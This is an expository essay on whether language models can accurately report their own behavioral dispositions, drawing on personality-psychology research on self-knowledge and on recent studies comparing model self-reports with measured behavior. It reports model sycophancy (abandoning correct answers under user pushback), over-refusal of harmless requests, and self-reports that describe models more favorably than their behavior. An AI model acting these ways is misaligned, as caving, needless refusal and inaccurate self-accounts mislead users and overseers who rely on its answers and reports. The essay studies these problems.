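# Which behavioral dispositions a language model can accurately report about itself

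## What it means for a model to report a disposition correctly

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to continue a text piece by piece. Developers then train it further to reply to users as an assistant. Users and researchers can ask the assistant about its own habits, such as whether it abandons a correct answer when someone objects, refuses harmless requests, or lies under pressure. Psychologists call the answer to such a question a self-report. Self-reports cost almost nothing to collect, whereas observing a model's behavior requires building realistic situations, running the model through them many times and scoring the results. For an assistant that uses software tools over dozens of steps, this is slow and expensive, and it still covers only a small part of what the assistant will encounter in use.

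The practical question is which dispositions a model reports accurately enough that its answer can replace measuring the behavior. A related question is whether two properties of traits from personality psychology predict which dispositions these are: observability (how easily an outsider can see the behavior) and evaluativeness (how far the trait is from neutral, as a virtue or a fault). Answering either question requires a definition of a correct report, and researchers use at least three.

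### Dispositions and reports

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations. Measuring one requires a set of situations, a rule for which responses count, and repeated sampling. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured sycophancy, which means agreeing with or yielding to a user against the evidence. They used 20 questions per subject from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models that covers 57 subjects. After the model answers, the user insists that a different option is correct. The score for each subject is the share of initially correct answers that the model then abandons. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) used about 2,300 everyday dilemmas on which a user might want advice. Each has two possible courses of action, one of which expresses a trait such as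 empathy or impulsiveness. They sampled 20 responses per dilemma and calculated the share that recommended the action that expresses the trait.

How often a model shows a disposition depends on both the model and the situation. A model that gives in to users 30 percent of the time on exam questions may do so far more or far less often when the subject is a user's business plan, so "how sycophantic is it?" can be answered only for specified situations.

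A single response is weak evidence about a rate. For example, one transcript of a model standing firm hardly distinguishes a model that gives in 5 percent of the time from one that gives in 30 percent of the time, because both usually stand firm.

A disposition also differs from a momentary internal state, which is the pattern of activity inside the network while it processes one prompt. Blandfort and Pawar argue that training could in principle connect a verbal report to a property of one response, because that property is present in the computation that produces the response. They argue that no single computation contains a rate across many contexts, since the rate depends on how the network would respond in each of them. They offer this as an interpretation of their results and have not demonstrated it, and they allow that training could store a summary of a model's tendencies much as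 it stores a fact. If they are right, success at reporting internal states would be little evidence of success at reporting dispositions.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out what Anthropic intends its model Claude to value and do, and Anthropic uses the document in training. A model could report the values and rules in such a document without a mistake, but researchers would still need to measure how often it follows them.

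The reports also come in different forms. In a questionnaire self-report, the model rates its agreement with general statements about itself. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about behaviors specific to assistants, such as refusing too readily or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered each item 30 times, every time in a fresh conversation. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a broad item, about being a cautious person, with a narrow one, about intending to flip cards carefully in a card game. The difference matters because even in people, broad traits predict specific acts only weakly, with correlations that rarely exceed about .20.

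In a self-prediction, the model forecasts its response to a given prompt, or how often it will show a behavior across a given set of prompts. Blandfort and Pawar asked for rates, and sometimes gave the model only a brief description of the situation and sometimes showed it the exact test questions. A self-prediction is in the same units as the behavior, unlike a rating from 1 to 5.

A report after the fact concerns a single act, as when a user asks the model why it just changed its answer or whether it relied on a hint. A model could report every such act correctly and still be unable to report how often it acts that way, so accuracy about single acts does not by itself show that it can report its dispositions accurately.

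### Order and level

Suppose a model gives in to pushback at different rates in four situations, and consider two reports it might make.

| Situation | Actual rate | Rising report | Flat report |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 0% | 25% |
| Second | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| Third | 30% | 10% | 25% |
| Fourth | 40% | 15% | 25% |

The usual measure of order is the Pearson correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together along a straight line. It ignores whether one list is higher overall than the other. The rising report has r = 1, but its average of 7.5 percent is 17.5 points below the true average of 25 percent, so anyone who read it as a statement of how often the model caves would be badly misled. The flat report has exactly the right level but no information about order. Its correlation is undefined because the report never varies, though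 Blandfort and Pawar score such a report as zero.

Which report is better depends on its use. A developer deciding where to add safeguards needs the order, while one deciding whether the model is fit for release needs the level. A single accuracy score hides this difference. The flat report has a lower average error than the rising one, 10 points compared with 17.5, even though it contains no information about order.

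The psychologist Lee Cronbach worked out the algebra for people who judge other people. Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, showed that a squared-error score mixes several separate abilities. Applied to one model across several situations, the same algebra gives

mean squared error = B² + S² + A² − 2rSA

where B is the average report minus the average actual rate, S is the standard deviation of the reports, A is the standard deviation of the actual rates, and r is their correlation. For the rising report this comes to 306.25 + 31.25 + 125 − 125 = 337.5, and nearly all of it is the error in level. For the flat report it is 125. Add 17.5 points to every figure in the rising report, though, and its error falls to 31.25, far below the flat one's. Someone who knows the size of a constant bias can subtract it. Nobody can recover an order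 that the report never contained.

By the formula, the error is smallest when S equals r times A, so a judge who cannot tell the situations apart should give nearly the same figure for all of them. A flat report can still get the overall level wrong. When Blandfort and Pawar asked Meta's Llama-3.3-70B how often it would abandon a correct answer under pushback, it answered 0 percent for every subject. Its measured rates varied between subjects, so some were above zero, and the report was wrong about the level as well as the variation.

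Besides comparing situations within one model, self-reports can correctly rank different models on a trait, which is what someone choosing between products needs. These abilities are separate, since every model might correctly report that it yields more readily on obscure questions than on easy ones while none could tell whether it yields more than its competitors do. Contreras tested the order of models. Taubenfeld and colleagues examined both order and level, and found that self-ratings often failed to predict how 25 models ranked on a trait. On impulsiveness, every model also rated itself below 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, while most recommended the impulsive action in more than half of the dilemmas. This suggests that the self-ratings were too low, but the middle of an agreement scale is not equivalent to a rate of 50 percent, and a report's level can be clearly right or wrong only if it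 is in the same units as the behavior.

Cronbach's full analysis, with many people judged on many items, has four parts. Elevation is the overall level. Differential elevation concerns which people score higher overall. Stereotype accuracy is knowledge of which items score high for people in general, and differential accuracy is knowledge of how a particular person departs from that pattern. The analysis fits language models only loosely, since Cronbach's judge rates many other people and a model asked about itself rates only one target. Stereotype accuracy still applies, because a model may order situations correctly by knowing how assistants usually behave. Such a report is accurate and may well be useful, but it is not evidence of privileged access, meaning self-knowledge that an outsider with the same evidence would lack.

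### Noise, and consistency without accuracy

Chance affects any measured rate of behavior. Suppose a model's true rates of giving in average 30 percent and differ between subjects with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 20 questions per subject, chance adds an error with a standard deviation of about 10 points (the square root of 0.3 × 0.7 / 20 is 0.102). Reliability is the share of the variance in a measurement that reflects real differences, here 100 / (100 + 105), or about 0.49. One way to estimate it in practice is to split the data in half at random and check how well the halves agree.

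Low reliability hides real relationships. The rule, known as attenuation, is

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the reports × reliability of the behavior)

With a true correlation of 0.60 and reliabilities of 0.81 and 0.49, the researcher will see a correlation of about 0.60 × √(0.81 × 0.49) = 0.38. Even a perfect predictor, with a true correlation of 1 and no noise of its own, could reach only √0.49 = 0.70, which is the noise ceiling. Blandfort and Pawar compute this ceiling for each combination of model and test, and they drop combinations with a reliability below 0.5. They would therefore drop the imaginary test above, which has a reliability of 0.49.

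Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability estimates what the correlation would be without noise. In Contreras's study, the human ratings of model behavior had reliabilities between .31 and .62 depending on the trait, which put the ceilings between about .55 and .78. For verbosity, the observed correlation between self-report and human ratings was .40, and the correction raises it to .71. This large increase deserves some suspicion, because the uncorrected estimate has a 95 percent interval from −.18 to .70 and dividing by a constant does not narrow it. Correction also does not create a relationship where the data show none, and the correlations for the other four traits stayed between −.18 and .26.

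The same study shows that a questionnaire can be highly consistent and still invalid. Its five scales each had a Cronbach's alpha of at least .93, and repeated runs gave almost the same scores. Yet the average correlation with human ratings of the models' behavior was .09. Alpha measures how closely the items on a scale agree with one another, and it rises when answers share a common source, whatever that source is. If a model answers every item about caution from one stock description of itself as a careful assistant, the items will agree almost perfectly, but the score may be unrelated to how often the model refuses requests. In the attenuation formula, reliability multiplies the true correlation, so high reliability can't make up for a true correlation of zero.

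In Contreras's data, items that asked about a tendency directly and items that posed a scenario about the same tendency ranked the 25 models in unrelated orders, which makes the stock-description account more believable. The study measured behavior with only 20 prompts, which may have failed to draw out some traits. Still, human raters and a panel of language models acting as judges agreed on behavior at an average of .51, so the prompts did bring out some differences between models that self-reports could have tracked.

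### Which self is in question

"You" in a question to a language model can mean the weights (the billions of learned numbers that make up the network), the assistant character that the company's further training produces, or a character that somebody has set up with a prompt. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe the network as something like an author able to write many characters, including the assistant, though they are unsure how complete this picture is. Prompted characters are easy to produce. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B is told that it is a researcher, and when asked who it is, it answers that it is a researcher. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), Google's Gemma model introduces itself as Gemma in an ordinary chat and as an archivist called Lyra Silversong in a role-play.

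Hao and Ho (2026) point out in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* that published rules for models do not settle what counts as a model's self. They also found that training can change a model's answer. Fewer than 1 percent of responses from five models initially accepted an identical copy as the same self, but 70 percent did after training on statements that a model is its weight file. The philosopher David Chalmers takes a narrower view in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, arguing that users talk to a virtual entity bound to one conversation's thread of memory. On that view, a user who asks about a disposition is asking the entity in one conversation how thousands of others behave.

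Testing self-reports mostly doesn't require settling the metaphysics, but it does require keeping track of which character is being tested and under what settings. The weights alone have no rate of giving in, because the same weights behave differently under different prompts. The rate belongs to the assistant character, or a prompted one, under stated settings, so the report has to come from the same character under the same settings as the behavior. Blandfort and Pawar even treat one model with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off as two separate identities.

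The researcher also has to collect the report and measure the behavior in separate conversations, because a model that can see its earlier answer may act to match it. Kocielnik and colleagues compared the two arrangements and found that, for sycophancy, report and behavior agreed within one conversation, but the agreement collapsed when the conversations were separate.

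## When people know their own traits better or worse than others do

Observability and evaluativeness come from research on how well people judge their own and each other's personalities. Psychologists have asked people to describe themselves, asked friends and strangers to describe the same people, and compared the answers with one another and, less often, with recordings of those people's behavior. Self-descriptions are much more accurate for some traits than for others. The two properties explain part of the difference, but how much varies a good deal between studies, and one careful study found no effect of evaluativeness.

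### Four steps to an accurate judgment

*The Accuracy of Personality Judgment*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, presents the psychologist David Funder's realistic accuracy model, which explains how people judge a trait correctly. The model has four steps. The person has to do something relevant to the trait, the behavior has to be available to the judge, the judge has to detect it, and the judge has to use it correctly. For example, someone who has never faced danger has given others no evidence of her courage. If she then rescues a family from a burning house, the judge has to be present, notice the rescue in the confusion, and attribute it to courage.

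A judgment can be accurate only if all four steps succeed, so modest failure rates compound. If each step succeeded 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, all four would succeed only about 41 percent of the time.

Observability mostly concerns availability and detection. A talkative person talks in nearly any company, so almost everyone who meets them sees the evidence, but a worrier can worry in silence. Much of this research uses the Big Five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness and neuroticism, which is a tendency towards anxiety and other unpleasant emotions. Funder cites a study in which people could judge extraversion, conscientiousness and intelligence with some accuracy after watching someone for five seconds, but needed at least several minutes to judge neuroticism, openness and agreeableness. In another study, people judged neuroticism better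 after watching someone in a stressful situation, such as giving a speech on camera, than after watching someone in a more relaxed one.

People are present for everything they do and know what they were thinking when they did it. Funder argues in W. W. Norton's *Accurate Self-Knowledge* that this gives them less of an advantage in judging their own traits than it seems to, because traits are comparative. To call people patient is to say that they are more patient than most others would be in the same situation. A traveler who shrugs off a rude airline clerk sees only one reaction, which feels natural. Someone further back in the line sees one passenger shrug and the next one shout, and can compare the two. Funder also describes Lenny Skutnik, who dived into the icy Potomac in 1982 to save a drowning air crash survivor and was afterwards reluctant to take any credit. Everyone else could easily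 see how unusual the rescue was, because dozens of people had stayed on the bank.

People's limited view of their own behavior can't be the whole explanation, though. Gosling, John and colleagues (1998), in *Do People Know How They Behave?*, describe an earlier experiment by Robins and John, in which people rated their own performance in a group discussion, either from memory or after watching themselves on video. Watching the video did not bring their ratings any closer to those of observers. If people had simply failed to notice what they were doing, the video should have helped. The error may instead arise in the last step, when people interpret what they have seen. They may prefer some interpretations to others, so evaluativeness should matter most at this step.

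### Which traits people agree about

John and Robins (1993) tested observability and evaluativeness together. People rated themselves on 76 traits, and four peers rated each of them on the same traits. For every trait, John and Robins calculated the correlation between self-ratings and a peer's ratings, and between two peers' ratings. They also had ratings of how observable and how evaluative each trait is. Gosling and colleagues later calculated evaluativeness as the distance from the midpoint of a nine-point desirability scale, so ratings of 1 and 9 both become 4, and a rating of 5 becomes 0.

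Across the 76 traits, observability correlated .38 with self-peer agreement. Evaluativeness correlated −.53 with self-peer agreement and −.35 with agreement between peers. So people find it harder to agree about virtues and faults in general, perhaps because peers have their own likes and dislikes, but even harder when one of them is judging themselves. On the ten most neutral traits, self-ratings agreed with peer ratings as well as peer ratings agreed with each other, at .34. This is evidence against the idea that self-perception is generally defective, and suggests that people judge themselves about as well as they judge others unless a trait reflects well or badly on them.

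Squaring the correlations shows that evaluativeness alone can account for about 28 percent of the differences between traits, and observability alone for about 14 percent. Some of the remaining variation is noise, because the study had only 50 people, and in a sample that small, chance typically moves a correlation by around .14. Average agreement was also low, at .19 between self and peer and .25 between peers. In a second study with 218 people, the figures were .20 and .22. Low figures are expected because each correlation compares one person's rating of a single trait with another person's.

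Allik and colleagues (2010), in *Variance Determines Self-Observer Agreement on the Big Five Personality Traits*, attribute the differences in agreement from trait to trait largely to how much people vary on each one. Suppose two judges each make errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. If people's true levels also have a standard deviation of 1 point, the two sets of ratings will correlate at 1 / (1 + 1) = .50. If the true levels have a standard deviation of only half a point, the correlation drops to 0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = .20, even though the judges are just as good as before. As the W. W. Norton chapter on accuracy notes, most people are fairly honest, friendly and kind, so ratings of such traits may bunch together at the favorable end, which would make agreement low even if nobody were deceiving themselves.

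Bunching must be part of the explanation. It does not easily explain why evaluativeness is more strongly related to self-peer agreement than to peer-peer agreement, or why the gap closes on neutral traits, since bunching should lower both kinds of agreement together. But it is a good reason not to treat a low self-peer correlation as a sign of self-deception when nobody has checked how well the peers agree with each other.

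Connelly and Ones (2010) pooled the evidence in three meta-analyses covering 263 samples and more than 44,000 people. Agreement between people's self-ratings and their friends' ratings of them was .51 for extraversion and conscientiousness, .50 for openness, .42 for neuroticism and .39 for agreeableness. These figures are much higher than those of John and Robins, in part because a questionnaire scale combines many items and so contains less noise than a rating on one trait. Agreement was higher for extraversion than for neuroticism, as expected given that extraversion is easier to observe. It was lowest for agreeableness, as expected for such an evaluative trait. Conscientiousness doesn't fit this pattern, because people also care whether they are reliable and hard-working, yet their self-ratings agree well with their friends' ratings.

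Connelly and Ones also found that being close to someone helps a judge more than seeing them frequently. Closeness helped most with traits that are hard to see, such as emotional stability, and very little with evaluative traits, such as agreeableness. In Funder's terms, a confidant has access to behavior that other people never see, but extra evidence helps little if the difficulty is in interpreting it.

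The ranking of traits by self-other agreement varies between studies. *The Influence of Actual Appraisals of Peers on the Self-Appraisals* (2021), a study of Chinese late adolescents, found medium to high agreement between self and peers on extraversion, low agreement on openness, and no significant agreement on agreeableness, emotional stability or conscientiousness. Extraversion again ranked highest, but conscientiousness dropped from joint first to the bottom group. This may be because classmates and close friends see different amounts of each other's work.

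### What happens when the standard is behavior

People judging a stranger's personality can agree with each other and still be wrong. Funder describes an experiment he ran with Melinda Blackman in which people watched between 5 and 30 minutes of video of a stranger in conversation and then described the stranger's personality. Agreement among the viewers barely rose, from .24 after 5 minutes to .26 after 30, while their agreement with the stranger's self-description rose from .21 to .27. Funder thinks people who know almost nothing about someone can still agree because their first impressions draw on shared stereotypes. However, the experiment treats the self-description as the truth, so it can't test whether the self-description is accurate.

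People also fall back on knowledge of the average person when they cannot see a trait. Cronbach called the resulting accuracy "stereotype accuracy." In *Intrapersonal Behavioral Coordination and Expressive Accuracy During First Impressions* (2021), strangers' judgments tracked what was distinctive about a person twice as closely on highly observable items as on less observable ones (coefficients of .16 and .08), but resembled the profile of a typical person much more on the less observable items (.85, compared with .43).

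Disagreement is just as ambiguous. If someone disagrees with their friends about their own anxiety, the friends may be wrong. People may therefore know a hidden trait of theirs very well even when their self-ratings correlate weakly with other people's ratings of them. Finding out who is right requires a measure of behavior that relies on neither side.

Gosling and colleagues compared people's reports of their own acts with observers' counts. They put 90 business students into mock committee meetings, mostly in groups of six, to divide bonus money among six employees. Each student had to argue for one employee and also help the group reach a fair result. Right after the 40-minute meeting, the students reported how often they had performed certain acts, such as telling a joke or interrupting someone, on a scale from "not at all" to "more than three times". Observers then went through the videotapes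 minute by minute and counted the same acts. The study covered 34 acts altogether, and four observers counted each one.

Agreement averaged .40 between two observers and .19 between a student and an observer. Observability correlated .38 with agreement between observers and .34 with agreement between student and observer. Evaluativeness made almost no difference, with correlations of −.14 and −.06. The more desirable an act was, the more student and observer agreed about it (.46), so they agreed least about undesirable acts.

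This appears to contradict the study by John and Robins, who also worked on this one. But Gosling and colleagues point out that their list had few neutral acts and only one extremely positive one. That makes it a poor test of whether neutral acts are easier to report, so the null result is only weak evidence against an effect of evaluativeness, and no evidence for one.

To measure accuracy, Gosling and colleagues compared each student's report with the combined count of all four observers. The average correlation was .24 over the 34 acts, and .40 over the 12 acts that the observers had counted most reliably. The correlations varied very widely among those 12 acts.

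| Kind of act | Acts | Average accuracy | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 4 | .61 | Told a joke to lighten a tense moment (.72); took charge (.57) |
| Conscientiousness | 3 | .44 | Outlined steps for the group (.45); reminded the group of the time limit (.41) |
| Agreeableness | 5 | .16 | Interrupted someone (.07); suggested giving some money to every candidate (.03) |

Neither observability nor desirability explains this table very well. Observers had no trouble counting any of the 12 acts, so the agreeableness acts were visible enough. Ten of the 12 were desirable, including the joke that people reported best and the suggestion about money that they reported worst. Across all 34 acts, the effect of the kind of act was also largely independent of observability and desirability. Acts that affect other people's interests and feelings seem to be hard to report for some other reason.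 People may remember what they meant by such an act, while an observer can only count what they did. Simine Vazire, the psychologist behind the asymmetry model described below, says something similar about bullies in a 2010 release from Washington University in St. Louis, *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds*. She says their insecurity and desire to be liked keep them from seeing how nasty their behavior is.

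The students' reports were also biased. Among acts that occurred equally often, they reported more of the desirable ones and more of the ones that are hard to observe. On an average desirable act, 57 percent of the students reported more than the observers had counted, 24 percent reported less and 19 percent matched the count. More narcissistic students tended to flatter themselves more, but the correlation was modest (.27).

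Vazire and Mehl (2008), in *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, measured behavior in ordinary life rather than in a short, unusual situation like a 40-minute committee meeting. For four days, 79 students wore a small audio recorder that switched on for 30 seconds every 12.5 minutes. This produced about 300 usable recordings per person, which research assistants coded. Beforehand, the students had rated how much they did each of 20 things compared with the average person. Up to three friends, relatives or partners also rated each student on the same list.

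Averaged over the 20 behaviors, self-ratings and the informants' combined ratings both correlated .26 with the recordings. A single friend's ratings correlated .23, so the informants' accuracy did not depend on pooling several opinions. Another 61 people had predicted that self-ratings would be more accurate for every behavior they considered except laughing.

The accuracy of self-ratings and informants' ratings differed more on some behaviors than the averages suggest. People were good judges of how much television they watched (.55, compared with .39 for informants). Their ratings of how much they attended class (.07) and talked one-on-one (−.06) were almost unrelated to what they did, while informants reached .33 and .25. People judged how much they argued better than informants did (.28, compared with −.05). Only the differences for attending class, talking one-on-one and arguing were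 statistically significant, and some of those may be due to chance, because there were 20 comparisons and 79 people.

The result for arguing conflicts with the expectation that people are blind to their visible faults, but it deserves limited weight. Arguments turned up in only about 0.2 percent of recordings, and many of the informants were relatives and hometown friends who were not around that summer. Vazire and Mehl also tested directly whether a behavior's observability or desirability predicted how accurately people judged it in themselves, and neither did. They consider this inconclusive because a microphone picks up only a narrow range of behavior. It can record that two people are talking, but hardly whether one of them is being considerate, and the traits people care most about are largely just as hard to record.

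Laboratory studies that Vazire and Mehl review are more favorable to informants. In one by Kolar and colleagues, informants' ratings correlated .44 with coded behavior, compared with .28 for self-ratings. In another by Levesque and Kenny, strangers' predictions of a person's extraverted behavior after a brief meeting correlated .65 with that behavior, compared with .39 for the person's own predictions. Studies of daily life had usually favored self-ratings, but they measured behavior by people's own later reports, which gave self-ratings an unfair advantage.

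### The self-other knowledge asymmetry model

*Who Knows What About a Person?* (Vazire, 2010) uses observability and evaluativeness to predict who judges a trait more accurately. Under its self-other knowledge asymmetry model, people should judge their own traits more accurately than others do when the traits are hard to observe, such as neuroticism, and less accurately when the traits are highly evaluative, such as intellect. *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (Vazire, 2010), an essay for the National Humanities Center, adds that people who know someone well should also judge that person's overt behavior better than the person does.

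John and Robins asked where self-ratings and peer ratings agree, whereas Vazire asked which are more accurate when they disagree. Answering Vazire's question requires a measure of where the person actually stands on each trait.

The study's 165 participants rated themselves and received ratings from four friends and up to four strangers. They took an IQ test, joined a group discussion without an appointed leader to show who took charge, and gave a two-minute speech about what they liked and disliked about their bodies to a stern experimenter with a camera. Coders watched the films for signs of anxiety, such as nervous movements of the hands and mouth. In all, the study measured six traits objectively.

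Self-ratings were more accurate than friends' ratings for anxiety and self-esteem, but less accurate for intelligence and creativity. The two did not differ in accuracy for talkativeness and assertiveness, and strangers identified extraverts as well as anyone. These results supported both main predictions, but not the additional idea that friends are better judges of overt behavior. Kolar and colleagues had found that acquaintances were more accurate than people themselves on both talkativeness and assertiveness, so the safest conclusion is that people have no special advantage in judging their own visible and fairly neutral traits.

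The anxiety result is stronger than it may look, because coders measured anxiety from its outward signs, the same evidence a friend would use, and self-ratings were still more accurate than friends' ratings. The evidence on evaluativeness is weaker because it rests on only two traits, both of them abilities. People may misjudge abilities such as intelligence for reasons unrelated to how they misjudge what they usually do, such as being kind or quarrelsome. One reason is that few people ever learn how they compare with others on an IQ test.

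Friends and family rated the participants more favorably than the participants rated themselves, but they were still better at telling the most intelligent and creative participants from the least. Their ratings were too high in level but roughly right in order, while self-ratings got the order wrong. Simple self-flattery therefore doesn't explain why people judge their own desirable traits poorly. In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire writes that some people overestimate themselves on such traits and others underestimate themselves.

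A bias that everyone shares would not do this, because it leaves people's rank order unchanged. But if the size of the bias varied between people as much as the trait itself and was unrelated to the trait, otherwise perfect self-ratings would correlate only 1/√2, or about .71, with the truth. The students in the mock committee meetings showed this kind of variation, since more than half overstated their desirable acts and about a quarter understated them. Self-reports on evaluative traits are therefore probably inaccurate because people differ in how favorably they see themselves, and applying the same correction to everyone would not remove those differences.

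Later work on abilities only partly supports the model. It often uses the Johari window, which sorts traits by whether they are known to the self, to others, to both or to neither. *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity* (2018) describes this scheme as the starting point of Vazire's research. *Believing in one's abilities* (2022) reviews a series of studies that use it. Others often judged people's verbal intelligence better than the people themselves did, as the model predicts for intelligence. Numerical intelligence and creativity were often at least partly known to both. The abilities to understand oneself and other people were known mainly to the self. Creativity is no less desirable in these studies than in Vazire's, so evaluativeness alone cannot determine who knows more.

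*Do People Know What They're Like in the Moment?* (Sun and Vazire, 2019) studied behavior over hours instead of general tendencies. For a week, 248 people wore an audio recorder and reported four times a day how extraverted, agreeable, conscientious and neurotic they were being. Observers listened to the recordings from the same periods and rated the same qualities. People could tell when they were being more extraverted or more conscientious than usual, and probably when they were being more neurotic. The evidence was weaker for agreeableness.

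This is the same weakness seen in the committee meetings, now found in everyday life with a different method. The finding helps show where the error enters. A person might notice every unkind remark and still add them up wrongly when asked for a general description. But if people already misjudge how agreeable they are being on a particular afternoon, their general descriptions are wrong because they draw on those misjudgments. Gosling and colleagues drew the same conclusion from their data, while allowing that generalizing might add more bias. Observers with only a sound recording are limited too, since they hear the tone of a reply but miss the smile that went with it.

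### Placing traits by both properties

Crossing the two properties gives four kinds of trait, but the boundaries between them aren't sharp. *An English list of trait words* (2022), a database of words that people rated for observability and desirability, gives "talkative" as an example of an easily seen trait and "intelligent" as one that is hard to see. Yet strangers can judge intelligence with slight accuracy after five seconds, and the W. W. Norton chapter on self-knowledge describes it as visible. Anxiety isn't entirely neutral either, but it matters less to most people's self-regard than intelligence does. Agreeableness would fall in both rows of the right-hand column, since anyone can hear an interruption but can't observe the consideration or contempt behind it.

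| | Fairly neutral | Strongly desirable or undesirable |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to see | Talkativeness, assertiveness: self, friends and strangers are about equally accurate | Interrupting, arguing: the model favors other people; self-reports of interrupting were very poor, but people judged their own arguing better than informants did |
| Hard to see | Anxiety, self-esteem: the self is more accurate than friends | Intelligence, creativity: friends were more accurate than the self in Vazire's study; later results agree for verbal intelligence and are mixed for creativity |

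## Whether observability and evaluativeness predict what models report correctly

If observability and evaluativeness worked in language models as they do in people, models would describe their visible and fairly neutral habits well, such as how much they write, and describe habits that reflect well or badly on them poorly. The evidence fits this only in part. Models' reports of their own wordiness show some relation to what observers see, but their reports of their own caution show none, although caution is the trait that observers judge most reliably. Training seems to make self-descriptions more favorable, but that alone does not explain why self-reports so often rank models wrongly.

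### Why the human pattern may not carry over

Unlike a person, a language model normally starts each conversation with no record of earlier ones, because talking to users does not change its weights. The exception is when a product saves notes about past chats and inserts them into the prompt. Raters who have read a hundred of the model's answers have therefore seen behavior that the model has no access to when it judges itself. In terms of Funder's four steps, this behavior is relevant to the trait but unavailable to the judge.

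The model's picture of itself has to come from other sources. One is the text it was first trained on, which contains a lot of writing about AI assistants, much of it about older ones. Another is the later assistant training, when developers can reward particular answers to questions about what the model is and how it behaves. This later training also acts on the model's own responses, so it could in principle give the model accurate information about them. But nothing in the process forces the model's self-description to match its behavior. For example, a developer can train a model to write shorter answers without training it to report that they are short.

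People write about observable habits, so complaints about long-winded chatbots end up in the training text, and a model may have learned from them that assistants are wordy. That would help it report how wordy assistants typically are, but not whether it is wordier than its competitors. People judge their own anxiety better than their friends do, presumably because they feel it. This advantage on hidden traits may not carry over to models, and no questionnaire can establish whether a model has comparable access to its own processing.

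Evaluativeness also needs a different explanation in models. People may misjudge their virtues and faults partly because they have a self-image to protect. A model's answers can be biased in the same way even if it has no self-esteem. If training rewards answers in which the assistant sounds careful and honest, the model will learn to give such answers whether or not they are true.

The consequences could differ from those of human vanity, which varies from person to person. If developers all reward similar virtues, every model's answers should shift by about the same amount, and the models' ranking would stay the same. The ranking would become less accurate if developers reward different self-descriptions, or if the answers cluster at one end of the scale and leave no room for differences.

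### Five traits in 25 models

Contreras's study is the closest so far to a test of observability in models. Earlier studies had mostly given models questionnaires written for people, so when the answers didn't match behavior, it was hard to tell whether the model couldn't report its behavior accurately or the questions didn't suit a chatbot. Contreras instead wrote 300 items about 12 habits that are known to vary among assistants, such as hedging, apologizing and refusing harmless requests. A typical item is "I would rather over-refuse than under-refuse."

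Contreras then used factor analysis, which finds groups of items whose answers rise and fall together across models. One hundred items fell into five groups, which became the five traits in the table below.

To measure behavior, Contreras assembled 20 everyday prompts, four for each trait, and sampled five responses to each from every model, 2,500 in all. One prompt for guardedness asks for a thriller scene in which the hero obtains a fake driver's license. One for verbosity asks how crocodiles differ from alligators. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the responses on five statements, one per trait, and a typical model's score is based on 37 of these ratings. Three language models also rated all the responses as judges, except that none rated responses from its own developer's models.

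| Trait | A high scorer | Self-report and humans | Self-report and LLM judges | Humans and LLM judges | Agreement among humans on the same response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | adapts to the user and engages | .18 | .53 | .59 | .18 |
| Deference | stays in scope, withholds judgment | −.10 | .14 | .25 | .20 |
| Guardedness | is cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | −.14 | −.11 | .63 | .43 |
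| Boldness | is original and opinionated | .10 | −.11 | .55 | .25 |
| Verbosity | adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | .40 | .20 | .53 | .42 |
| Mean | | .09 | .13 | .51 | |

The first three numeric columns show correlations across the 25 models, and the last shows a correlation among raters of single responses. The average correlation between self-report and human ratings has an interval of −.07 to .18, which rules out even moderate accuracy on average, at least on these prompts.

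Verbosity seems to offer modest support for observability, since anyone can see that an answer contains a preamble nobody asked for. Self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (.12), so it tracks unrequested additions more closely than length. Its .40 correlation with human ratings also depends heavily on one model. GPT-5.4 Nano described itself as far less wordy than any other model did, 3.7 standard deviations below the average, and humans also rated it the least wordy. Because a Pearson correlation is essentially an average of products of standardized scores, this one model contributes about .27 of the .40. Leaving out one developer's models at a time gives correlations from .20 to .47. In a separate, more encouraging analysis, Contreras correlated self-reports with human ratings within each prompt. Of the 20 correlations, 13 were positive, and verbosity was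 the only trait whose average correlation (.22) was reliably above zero.

The results for guardedness suggest that being easy to observe is not enough to make a trait easy to report. Human raters agreed with each other, and with LLM judges, more about guardedness than about any other trait, yet the models' self-reports correlated −.14 with the human ratings. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while humans rated it almost two standard deviations above the average.

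Across the five traits, agreement among human raters correlates only .14 with the accuracy of self-reports. Without guardedness, the correlation would be .79. Five traits are too few for either figure to be a reliable estimate, as the large effect of dropping one trait shows. One clear counterexample is still enough to refute the claim that observability suffices for accurate self-reports, but establishing what distinguishes the traits that models report accurately would take much more evidence.

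### Whether evaluativeness explains the failure on caution

Contreras hypothesizes that training treats caution as more of a virtue than elaboration, so models describe themselves as careful regardless of how cautious they are. This would be an effect of evaluativeness, but the study had no ratings of how desirable each trait is. John and Robins had such ratings for their 76 human traits.

The hypothesis as stated does not fit the scores very well. Self-rated guardedness ranged from 2.77 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 4.67 (Gemini 3.1 Flash) on a five-point scale, so the models did not all describe themselves as careful. The differences between their self-ratings also had little to do with their behavior. Gemini 3.1 Flash rated itself the most guarded of the 25 models, but humans rated it one of the least guarded. Humans rated Claude Haiku 4.5 well above average in guardedness, although it described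 itself as less guarded than average.

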